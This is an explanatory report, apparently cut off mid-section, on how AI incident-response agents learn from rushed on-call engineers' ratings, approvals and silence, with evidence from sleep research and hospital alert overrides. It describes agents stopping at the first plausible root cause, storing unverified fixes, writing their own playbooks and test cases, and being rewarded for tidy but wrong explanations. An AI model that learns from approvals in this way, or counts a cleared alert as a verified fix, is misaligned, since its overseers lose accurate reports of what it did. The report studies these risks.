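# Training autonomous incident-response agents on feedback from overloaded on-call engineers

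## Incident-response agents and the ways they learn from engineers

An incident-response agent is an AI system that investigates failures in production software (software in live use) and proposes or carries out repairs. Datadog, PagerDuty and incident.io sell such agents, and Google, Microsoft and ByteDance have built their own. This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the use of engineering methods to keep large services available, so vendors often call the product an "AI SRE".

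Most incident-response agents change with use. Engineers rate their conclusions, approve or reject their proposals, correct them in writing and close the tickets, and some of this feedback guides the agents in later incidents. But these engineers are often tired, interrupted or busy with a second failure, so they may not have time to check the agents' work. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an incident-response agent on feedback from exhausted engineers and measures the result. For now, what an agent learns under these conditions has to be inferred, starting with how agents collect feedback and where they store it.

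### One alert, answered by a person

Suppose a company's login service has a memory leak, meaning that it keeps claiming memory without giving it back, so the operating system kills it about every two hours. At 2:47 a.m., failed logins cross a threshold, and monitoring software sends an alert, called a page, that wakes the on-call engineer by phone. This engineer must answer alerts about the service during a set shift. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that people use directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. The first limit is short because a service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter.

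The engineer acknowledges the page and looks at the telemetry, the data that running systems produce about themselves. Telemetry includes metrics such as memory use, logs of individual events, and traces that follow one request through many services. There may also be a runbook, a document that lists the steps for a known kind of problem. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes the next stage as the hypothetico-deductive method, in which the engineer thinks of causes that would explain the telemetry, then tests each one by looking for evidence against it or by changing the system in a controlled way and observing the result.

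In a major outage, though, Google tells its engineers to resist the urge to begin there and to first get the system working as well as it can. An action that does this is called a mitigation. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends keeping a few ready that work without a full understanding of the outage, such as rolling back to an earlier version, moving traffic elsewhere or adding capacity. Our engineer restarts the login service. Memory use drops, logins succeed and the alert clears at 3:05. The root cause, the fault whose removal would stop the failure from returning, is still in the code, so the service will run out of memory again at about five.

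The restart was reasonable. Mace argues that teams should shorten the time to mitigation and leave the explanation for afterwards, because users suffer only while the outage is visible. This depends on someone returning to the problem later. For that, teams write a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions taken, the root cause and the follow-up work. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough. Google estimates that the full job, from analysis through postmortem and bug fixes, takes six hours per incident on average, and concludes that a twelve-hour shift has room for two incidents. An engineer with five has to skip some of this work, and the ticket closed at 3:05 has the same status as one closed after six hours of work.

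### The same alert, answered by an agent

incident.io's explainer *What is an AI SRE agent?*, updated in November 2026, divides the agent's work into five steps: observe, correlate, hypothesize, propose or act, and learn. It is a close copy of what the engineer did. The alert itself starts the agent, with no human request. It reads the metrics and logs for the login service and lists recent changes, and it finds that memory use began to climb after Thursday's release. It then writes down candidate causes, say a leak in the new code, a surge of traffic, or a memory limit that someone set too low.

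The agent tests its hypotheses by running more queries. If traffic was flat all night, for example, it can rule out a traffic surge. According to Tai, in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate*, Datadog's agent labels each hypothesis validated, invalidated or inconclusive, and chooses its next query based on the last result. This separates an agent from an automated runbook, which runs the same steps whatever it finds. The agent is also quick. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, the chief executive of the incident-response company iLert, sets a four-minute target for a finished root-cause analysis, because a person takes two minutes to acknowledge the page and two more to get to the laptop. The engineer therefore tends to start with a finished analysis. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes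 a case from Amazon's Kiro team in which the on-call engineer's part was to read a diagnosis and type one sentence.

Agents differ in what they are allowed to do next. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's scale of autonomy. A level 1 agent only investigates, a level 2 agent carries out a change once a human has approved it, a level 3 agent acts alone in well-defined situations, and a level 4 agent would run incidents from start to finish. AI Operator, which Google uses as a first responder to alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. incident.io's agent drafts a code change for an engineer to review and never changes production itself.

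After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a predefined period. If the alert has cleared, the loop ends; if the incident is continuing, the agent investigates again. The length of that wait matters a great deal for the login service, because a restart stops the alerts for two hours. A check after twenty minutes would show a healthy service even though the leak was still there. The cleared alert is therefore no evidence of whether the agent had identified the leak correctly before it acted.

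Agents also have a known weakness in identifying root causes, and they rely on human judgment to correct it. Cognition's agent solved every case on one benchmark of live faults, yet Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that in real production systems agents still stop at the first plausible root cause, and an engineer has to tell them to dig deeper. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, likewise describes a model that is excellent at reading logs but still confuses correlation with cause. Cognition now runs a second agent alongside the first to challenge its reasoning. Without such a reviewer, the on-call engineer has to push the agent to dig deeper, and may have just woken up.

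### What an engineer's response records

Operator feedback is anything an engineer does that the system stores as a judgement of the agent. It comes in six forms, all of which lose information.

| Form | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A verdict on the investigation as a whole | Which part was right; whether the engineer opened the evidence |
| Approval or rejection | That a person let a proposal through or stopped it | The reason, and what happened afterwards |
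| Written correction | The engineer's own account of the cause | How sure the engineer was, and what there was no time to examine |
| Takeover | The steps of the person who stepped in | Why they stepped in; whether their repair was the right one |
| Closed ticket | That somebody ended the incident at a certain time | Whether the fault is gone |
| Silence | Nothing | Whether the engineer agreed, disagreed or never looked |

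Silence is probably the most common feedback from engineers. Yildiz says that iLert can time its analyses exactly but cannot measure their accuracy well, because that would take a thumbs up or down, which users do not give even when the product prompts them. An agent can still learn without these ratings. Datadog's *Knowledge Sources*, the documentation for its agent, describes "automatic memories". After each investigation, the agent stores the root cause it found and retrieves it the next time the same monitor fires, with no action from anyone. If the agent blamed Thursday's traffic for the login failures and nobody objected, the next investigation may begin from traffic. Google's on-call chapter describes a similar temptation for people to assume that an alert firing for the fourth time in a week has the same cause as the first three.

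In Datadog's product, every positive rating creates a memory, but a negative rating creates one only if the engineer adds details in the chat. The rule is reasonable, since an agent can learn little about the right answer from a bare "wrong". But rushed engineers are less likely to add details, so the less time they have, the more the stored memories will lean towards agreement.

What an approval shows depends on what the engineer is approving. At Google, when an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which exact mitigations were applied, and the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the results "Golden" labels, a grade they reserve for data verified by human experts, and say the design spares engineers the tedium of separate labelling. Because the question is narrow and the engineer has usually just carried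 out the action, a quick click is likely to be right about what was done. It is much weaker evidence that the action was the best one or that it dealt with the cause.

ByteDance's agent Vigil answers customers' questions in support chats alongside human analysts. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes an "Accept" button that either a customer or an analyst can press. Pressing it marks the question as resolved, and the system also treats it as "verified ground truth" for later learning. Because pressing it also frees the analyst from the conversation, an analyst with thirty chats open has a reason to press it whether or not the answer is right.

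Written corrections carry the most information and take the most effort. Datadog asks for the root cause, not its symptoms, along with the services involved and links to the telemetry. Its model answer describes a leak in a session cache that kills a login service every two hours. Few people will write that at three in the morning. Barton explains in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that when Datadog turns customers' feedback into test cases, the agent itself fills in thinner comments, so that "it was slow" becomes a statement about elevated latency in a particular service. Validation time per case fell by more than 95% in a week, and the company reduced human review as confidence grew. Datadog compared the agent's versions with human judgements and sends low-confidence cases to a reviewer, which should catch many errors. But a test case made this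 way is partly the agent's own interpretation of a busy person's remark, and the company then uses such cases to decide whether the agent is improving.

When an engineer takes over from an agent, the agent can learn to imitate the engineer's actions. Microsoft's ActionNex, an assistant for managing large cloud outages, learns from the actions people take, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ActionNex*, call an "implicit reward signal". In their evaluation on Azure outages, 71.4% of the agent's recommendations matched actions in the human record. This figure measures agreement with the responders, so if they restarted a service that needed a rollback, recommending a restart counts as a success. ActionNex also keeps a library of past outages that notes whether each action worked, which gives it some protection against learning such mistakes, provided the outcome wasn't recorded too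 early to know.

### Where the feedback goes

Many deployed agents learn by reading notes and never update the underlying model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. "Training" here therefore means any process by which engineers' past responses change what an agent does next. Those responses can end up in four places, and a mistake has different effects in each.

**Agent memory** consists of stored notes and lessons that the agent looks up during later incidents. Liu and colleagues prefer it to reinforcement learning because retraining is costly and happens offline, while the facts of an outage change by the hour. But fast updates also let errors spread quickly. Vigil's knowledge base can change in the middle of a support session, so a bad answer could in principle resurface the same day. How widely an error spreads depends on where the memory can be retrieved. Datadog ties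 automatic memories to a single monitor, whereas Cognition lets a whole organization share what its agent has learned, including bad lessons. An advantage of memory is that people can inspect and correct it. Datadog's customers can view and delete memories, and ActionNex keeps its knowledge as text so that experts can audit and correct it. That review is optional, however, and someone has to suspect an entry before looking for it.

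**Playbooks and prompts** are standing instructions, and agents increasingly write their own. PagerDuty's agent updates runbooks with "what worked", according to Nasser (2025) in *We Built an SRE Agent With Memory And It's Transforming Incident Response*. The announcement lists checking that service has recovered among the agent's functions, but later describes that check as coming soon. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) presents an agent that distills each resolved incident into playbooks and detectors, sometimes several at once, and that became faster and cheaper over a stream of 200 incidents. *Incident Memory* (2026) mines old tickets for recurring sequences of steps. From one public dataset it extracted 39 playbooks, which covered 84.3% of the test incidents. A sequence qualifies if responders repeated it, so a habit of restarting the login service would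 presumably qualify as well as a real repair.

A wrong instruction takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, and it can affect many more investigations than a wrong memory. Datadog's customers can write a file of general guidance, and the company's sample includes a list of known false alarms that the agent should classify as expected unless it sees further impact. An engineer woken three times by the login alert might well add it to such a list. Every investigation that uses the file would then start by assuming that the crashes are normal. Anyone with access can read the line and delete it in seconds, but people follow runbooks too, and after a few months a bad line looks like established practice.

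**Fine-tuning** means continuing a model's training on selected examples so that its weights change. Google fine-tunes models on knowledge of its internal tools and common failure patterns, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that the Golden labels help to refine models. An error in the examples has no effect until the next training run and release, but then it reaches everywhere the new model is used. People with access to the dataset can inspect the bad example, but nobody can find it by reading the weights. To remove its effect, they have to retrain without it or return to an earlier model. Google tests its agents every night against recent incidents, which should stop many regressions. However, the Golden data also supplies the answer key, so a mistake in both the training examples and the key will pass.

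**A reward for reinforcement learning** is the remaining destination. In reinforcement learning a model tries things, receives a number for each attempt (the reward), and a training process adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. When the number comes from people's judgements, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers of chatbots use widely. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to assign each output a score *r* such that the scores predict the choices, usually by the formula

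P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A scores 2 points higher, its chance rises to about 88%. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The judges' choices are the only outside information in *r*, so if they chose a tidy explanation over the correct one because it was faster to read, the tidy one counts as better in training.

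Public accounts of incident-response agents describe little training of this kind so far. Google says that records of human responses feed a "Reinforcement Loop" for its agents but doesn't say what the reward is. ActionNex also uses the word "reinforcement" but stores its lessons as text, and Rachleff and colleagues list specialized post-training for SRE among the techniques that better general models have made unnecessary. When a company does train an agent this way, errors enter slowly, as with fine-tuning, and are harder to trace. The reward model combines thousands of judgements into one score, so engineers looking for the source of a bad habit would have to trace it from the agent's behavior to the reward model and then to the clicks, and retrain both the reward model and the agent. Hurried approvals of restarts on one team could also make restarts slightly more likely for every service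 the agent manages, including services whose engineers checked everything.

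## How on-call load and broken sleep affect engineers' judgement

### How much work is too much

Google's limit of two incidents per shift is meant to protect the quality of engineers' work. *Tenets of SRE*, a section of the first chapter of Google's SRE book, says the limit gives engineers enough time to handle each incident accurately, restore normal service and then look into what happened.

Google adds that the median day should have no incidents. If one component pages the team every day, the team will exceed the limit as soon as anything else breaks. Google also caps operational work at 50% of an SRE's time, so that engineers can spend the other half on projects that prevent failures. On-call duty can take up at most 25% of their time, so a team that always has two people on call, for a week at a time, needs at least eight engineers. Google prefers to split larger teams between distant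 sites, so that each site covers its own daytime and nobody works nights.

These rules apply to incidents, but most survey figures are for alerts, and one incident can set off many alerts. In a February 2026 survey of 1,039 people in SRE and related jobs, 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts called for action (Carrier Management, 2026). The survey was run by NeuBird AI, a company that sells incident-response agents. A team with ten alerts a day, fewer than 30% of which called for action, would have fewer than three real problems a day, which is within Google's limit of four over two twelve-hour shifts. Much of the overload therefore seems to come from alerts that need no action, though these wake people too. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said that engineers ignore or dismiss alerts at least occasionally.

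In NeuBird's survey, nearly 40% of organizations reported burnout symptoms in more than a quarter of their on-call engineers. Only 40% of the respondents were practitioners, and the rest were managers and executives describing other people, so the figure shouldn't be read as a measurement of burnout. NeuBird also has a commercial interest in reporting high burnout.

Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) is also from a vendor, one that sells monitoring software, and draws on 418 responses from July and August 2025. The median respondent spent 34% of working time on toil, meaning repetitive manual work that keeps a system running without improving it. That was more than the year before but below Google's 50% cap, so the typical respondent was not overloaded by this measure. Overload is probably concentrated in certain teams and on certain nights, so an industry average is weak evidence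 of whether a particular engineer was overloaded when they clicked "approve".

Alert counts alone don't show how on-call work affects engineers. In *Improving On-call Fatigue*, Barteneva (2021) surveyed and interviewed about 240 engineers and found that team culture, autonomy and the power to change things all contributed significantly to their satisfaction with on-call work. She recommends that teams also track interrupted sleep, incident length and other interruptions during the shift. A company training an agent could store these measures with each rating, which would at least show whether the engineer who gave it had been woken repeatedly that night.

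### Poor sleep on quiet nights

Being on call can disturb sleep even if the phone never rings. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* attributes this to the fear of missing a call and to uncertainty about whether one will come and what it will require. *On-call work and health* describes a study in which 198 train engineers in the United States kept activity logs for two weeks. They had more trouble falling asleep and staying asleep when they were on call.

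The size of the effect is less clear. In *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia*, 80% of 211 workers said they regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, but 66% said the same of ordinary working days. *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue* (Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 157 Dutch on-call workers and found no systematic link between the amount of on-call duty and outcomes such as fatigue or difficulty performing. The Dutch study used a single round of self-reports, and people who cope badly with on-call work may have already left such jobs.

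The time of day when an engineer gives feedback is probably a poor guide to how tired they are, because a rating given at two in the afternoon may come from someone who lay awake the night before waiting for a page.

### The first fifteen minutes after waking

Sleep inertia is a period of grogginess and poor performance after waking. Bruck and Pisani (1999), in *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance*, tested it on twelve people in a sleep laboratory. A fire alarm woke each person twice, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. The participants then spent half an hour sending a simulated truck and helicopter to fight spreading forest fires while the wind changed. Their score was the share of trees and houses they saved.

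An earlier account of the experiment, the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), gives results for each three-minute round. The percentages below compare each score with the same people's score when fully awake, after subtracting what would have survived if they had done nothing.

| Minutes after waking | From deep sleep | From REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
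| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | 104% |

With twelve people, some of the movement from row to row is surely chance. The two accounts also differ on how long the problem lasts. In the 1997 report, performance returns to normal after about twelve minutes, but according to the published abstract it may still be as much as 20% below normal after thirty. In another experiment, summarized in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation*, nine well-rested people were worse at adding two-digit numbers just after waking than after more than 24 hours awake. The worst effects came in the first three minutes and had mostly gone by ten, though traces could last two hours. So the large impairment seems to end within about a quarter of an hour, and a smaller one may last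 longer.

iLert aims for its incident-response agent to finish its analysis in four minutes, because that is when the engineer reaches the laptop. If the fire-fighting results carry over, an engineer woken from deep sleep would read it at roughly three quarters of normal performance. The engineer in our login example closes the ticket eighteen minutes after the page, when the worst of the impairment should be over. During an outage, an engineer often has to give approval before fully waking up, but can leave the rating until later.

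Sleep inertia may be worse on call than in the laboratory. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, it is stronger when people wake between about three and five in the morning, or when they are already short of sleep. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, also found that 42 people were groggier after a three-hour night that followed a night without sleep. People who did five minutes of breathing exercises and movement reacted 49 milliseconds faster than a control group over the next twenty minutes and had fewer lapses of attention. The study was small and exploratory, and everyone involved knew who was in which group.

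An engineer who has just been woken may be no more likely than usual to accept the first plausible cause the agent offers. The best available test of something similar measured anchoring, the tendency of a suggested figure to pull people's estimates towards it. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 104 students and staff at a German university to a phone call between 2:30 and 4:00, either at night or in the afternoon. The participants heard a suggested figure and then estimated quantities such as the population of Rome. Those woken at night rated themselves much sleepier (5.3 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and reported making less effort, but the suggested figure influenced them no more than it did the afternoon group.

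Unlike guessing a number, though, checking a diagnosis requires investigation. If sleepy engineers put in less effort, they will probably open fewer logs and write shorter corrections, whether or not the agent's first answer particularly influences them. Frech and colleagues also cite an experiment closer to incident response, in which junior officers woken early for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than officers who had slept normally. On this evidence, cursory corrections are a safer prediction than blind agreement, but nobody has tested either prediction on engineers reviewing an agent.

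### After a short or missed night

One experiment has directly tested how sleep loss affects software developers. Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, gave 45 computer science students in Italy ninety minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin. Twenty-three of the students had agreed to stay awake the night before. Their programs passed about 14% of the automated checks on average, compared with 29% for the students who had slept. The sleepless students also did less work in the programming environment, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

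The true effect could be much smaller or larger than a halving, because the students chose their own groups and the estimate has a wide margin of error. Writing a new program after no sleep is also very different from reading a diagnosis after five hours' sleep. Fucci and colleagues mention a much larger analysis of over 31,000 users of Microsoft products, in which one night of less than six hours' sleep made people's reactions at most 4% slower. That change is far too small to notice in an engineer's clicks.

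After short sleep, accuracy may suffer more than speed. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people did rapid decision tasks after a night without sleep, again after three hours of recovery sleep, and again after a full night. Three hours restored some of their speed, but they still too often responded too early or when they should have held back. A full night restored both speed and accuracy. An engineer who sleeps three hours between incidents might therefore approve proposals at a normal pace but check them less well, and a company that uses response time to spot tired reviewers would miss the problem. This is only a hypothesis, because reviewing production repairs is very different from button-pressing tasks.

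Sleep loss also seems to make it harder to learn from bad outcomes. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reviews studies of a card game in which players must work out which decks pay best from their wins and losses. Sleep-deprived players did worse, even though sleep loss has little effect on logical reasoning. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that people were already worse at using negative feedback after eight hours of deprivation.

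Suppose the login service crashes at one o'clock, a tired engineer approves a restart, and the service crashes again at three. The second crash is evidence that the restart did not remove the cause. If the engineer gives that evidence too little weight and approves another restart, the agent's memory will contain two approvals for an action that had already failed once. The experiments make this plausible, but they used artificial games, and a repeated alert is a more obvious sign of failure than a run of losing cards.

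### Interruptions and pressure to restore service

Alerts also interrupt people who are awake. In a 2014 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Erik Altmann and colleagues, interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in a sequence of steps, but did not increase mistakes within each step. Gloria Mark, who studies attention at work, found in 2008 that people interrupted during an office task compensated by working faster. They finished sooner, with no loss of quality, but felt more stress and time pressure.

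These results suggest that an interrupted engineer will often still repair the service correctly. Engineers are most likely to skip steps that have no immediate consequence if missed, such as giving the agent feedback. A request for a rating usually arrives at the end of an incident, when a busy engineer is turning to the next one. Ratings are therefore likely to be missing most often on the worst nights, which would leave the agent with feedback mostly from easy incidents and quiet shifts.

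In NeuBird's survey, 61% of organizations estimated that downtime costs them at least $50,000 an hour. At that rate, an engineer who spends five minutes testing the agent's diagnosis before approving a restart costs the company about $4,000. Approving the restart before testing the diagnosis is often the right decision, as Mace's advice on mitigation implies. NeuBird's chief executive says that companies track average time to resolve an incident more than any other measure, which gives teams a reason to close tickets early.

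The danger in training the agent is that engineers may rate a fix before they know whether it worked. If the engineer gives a thumbs up at 3:05, when the alert clears, the system records a positive rating nearly two hours before the login service runs out of memory again. This can happen without any loss of judgement, since a rested engineer in a hurry would leave the same record.

Google's on-call chapter claims that stress hormones push people away from deliberate reasoning and towards immediate, habitual action. It relies on general research about stress and includes no measurements of Google's engineers. It recommends giving on-call engineers clear ways to call for help and well-defined procedures, so that they feel safe enough to think deliberately.

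### What tired engineers still get right

Acting from habit sometimes works well. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made under time pressure. They had rarely compared options. Usually they recognized a familiar type of situation and did what normally works for it. An engineer who has seen the login service run out of memory twenty times may likewise need only a glance at the graph to recognize the problem.

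Klein's interviews are better evidence of how commanders decided than of how often they were right. He and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on biased judgement, later agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Recurring failures in a stable service meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet on an overloaded team, because an engineer who never gets to the follow-up work may never learn that a quick diagnosis was wrong.

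Practised skills also hold up fairly well when people are short of sleep. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* includes a study of twelve oil refinery operators who ran a simulated distillation plant after either seven hours of sleep or less than four. The short night made no significant difference to how long the plant stood idle, though a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate effect. In another study, fifteen soldiers who slept two hours a night hit targets as accurately as before but were worse at telling friend from foe when the task was demanding. If on-call engineers are similar, they will carry out a familiar repair well but have more trouble telling apart two causes that look alike. Their feedback about what was done would then be more reliable than their feedback about why the service failed.

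The on-call engineer may also know things that a later reviewer does not. Barteneva urges teams to write down the "tribal knowledge" of long-serving colleagues about how their systems fail, because much of it isn't in any runbook. Suppose the agent attributes an incident to traffic, and the engineer answers only "no" because the same graph appeared last spring and traffic wasn't the cause. A reviewer with only the telemetry might judge that answer careless.

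In NeuBird AI's *Lessons from the Grind* (2026), Antoni Sawicki, an engineer who now works for the company, recalls two kinds of quickly closed incidents. He understood some early and fixed them in about half an hour, then spent hours gathering evidence for the postmortem. Teams had marked others "resolved" by morning although the cause was still there. The ticket would look much the same in both cases, so a company that discarded everything its engineers typed at 3 a.m. would lose correct diagnoses along with the wrong ones.

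## Hospital alerts and what busy clinicians' responses to them record

Hospitals have the best records of how busy experts respond to a machine's advice. Software has warned doctors about risky prescriptions for more than twenty years, and it logs what they do about each warning. Researchers have checked patients' charts to see whether the doctor or the software was right.

### What an override is

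When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's record and a database of rules. An alert appears if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, takes another drug that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak for the dose. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a typical alert system for an experiment. Their alert described the problem and linked to a drug reference. The doctor could remove the drug or override the alert by entering a reason.

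Some hospitals use passive alerts, which appear beside the order and need no response. Overriding one means only that the doctor left the order as it was. Whether or not an alert requires a response, the log entry for an override looks much like an engineer's rejection of an agent's proposal, and is easily misread as the doctor's judgment that the alert was wrong.

### How often the doctor was right

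*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers later judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Making these judgements is slow. For *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher and then a senior physician reviewed the records behind 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, and took disagreements to a third reviewer.

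How often doctors override a type of alert is a poor guide to how often they are right to do so. The figures below come from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient clinics, one of the 23 studies.

| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
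| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with nearly all of the allergy overrides and few of the kidney overrides. If the reviewed cases were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A model that treated every override as evidence of a bad alert would learn to hide both kinds about equally often.

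The reviewers' judgements have problems too. Across the 23 studies, the share of drug-interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences in hospitals' alerts, patients and criteria. Also, an appropriate override doesn't always mean the alert was mistaken. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was "will monitor", meaning they accepted that the risk existed and promised to watch for it.

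In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 cases involving 20 frequently overridden medication alerts at a Seoul emergency department. They included alerts that doctors seemed to follow as well as ones they overrode. The alert was clinically relevant in 7% of the 200 cases logged as overrides and 7.7% of the 182 logged as followed, so the logged response gave almost no information about whether an alert was relevant.

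Part of the explanation is that many doctors deleted the order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, and the override rate came to 92.9%. In an earlier study that relied on the log alone, the same group had found a rate of 61.9%, though for a different mix of alerts. With the re-orders counted, 15 of 355 overrides involved a relevant alert, compared with 13 of the other 27 cases. So what doctors did over the next two days was much better evidence of an alert's relevance than their first response. Some of that improvement is circular, because the reviewers judged relevance partly by whether the alert had helped the doctor. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately.

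The response also depends on who gives it and when. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 102,887 emergency-department alerts, residents overrode 64% and senior faculty 56%. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update the patient's resuscitation status just then. The log rarely shows that such a dismissal was about timing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, with no reason recorded for 37.7%.

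### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts as the alerts become more numerous and a larger share are false alarms. The term is used loosely. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, for example, uses it for both a high override rate and a shift from careful to automatic thinking. But a high override rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians have stopped thinking carefully, because a fully attentive doctor who receives mostly useless alerts should override most of them.

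*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may be overloaded and lack the time or attention to pick out the useful alerts, or they may become desensitized and respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. The study used records from 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of New York health centers between January 2010 and June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

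Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If the effect compounds, as the statistical model assumes, three extra reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The numbers of patients and visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

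Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Of the six newly introduced reminders they could follow for long enough to test for it, only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

These results complicate the idea that busy people give worse feedback, but they don't refute it. Visits per year is a crude measure of workload, and the records contained nothing about interruptions or time pressure during each decision. No one checked which overrides were mistakes, either. For incident-response agents, the most useful hint is that the number of prompts within one case may matter more than the number of cases. An agent that asks an engineer to approve six small steps and then rate the result might get less attention for each request than one that asks once.

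Repeated alerts can also make counts of responses misleading. When a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time, the chance of a later override was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Ten overrides of one alert for one patient may therefore reflect a single judgement repeated nine times. Likewise, an engineer who dismisses the same login alert four times in a week may have looked into it only once. Counting all four dismissals in a training set would then give that one judgement four times its proper weight.

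### When the machine is wrong

Experts can also trust a machine too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of excessive trust. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and the review concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

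Lyell and colleagues tested for automation bias by having 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. Without any alerts, students missed it in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. When the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, students missed the danger in 78% of cases and left out the safe drug in 64%. The students had been told beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available throughout.

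Interruptions and more complicated cases didn't increase the bias. But each interruption was a single dose calculation and no real patient was waiting, so the experiment is weak evidence about an on-call engineer handling two outages in one night. It does show that many people can accept wrong advice even when they aren't overloaded.

Experience gives partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

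*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the largest recent experiment, by Ohio State University engineers Morey, Rayo and Woods. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and said how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI help, with an AI-predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Good performance meant more concern for the patients who had emergencies and less for those who didn't.

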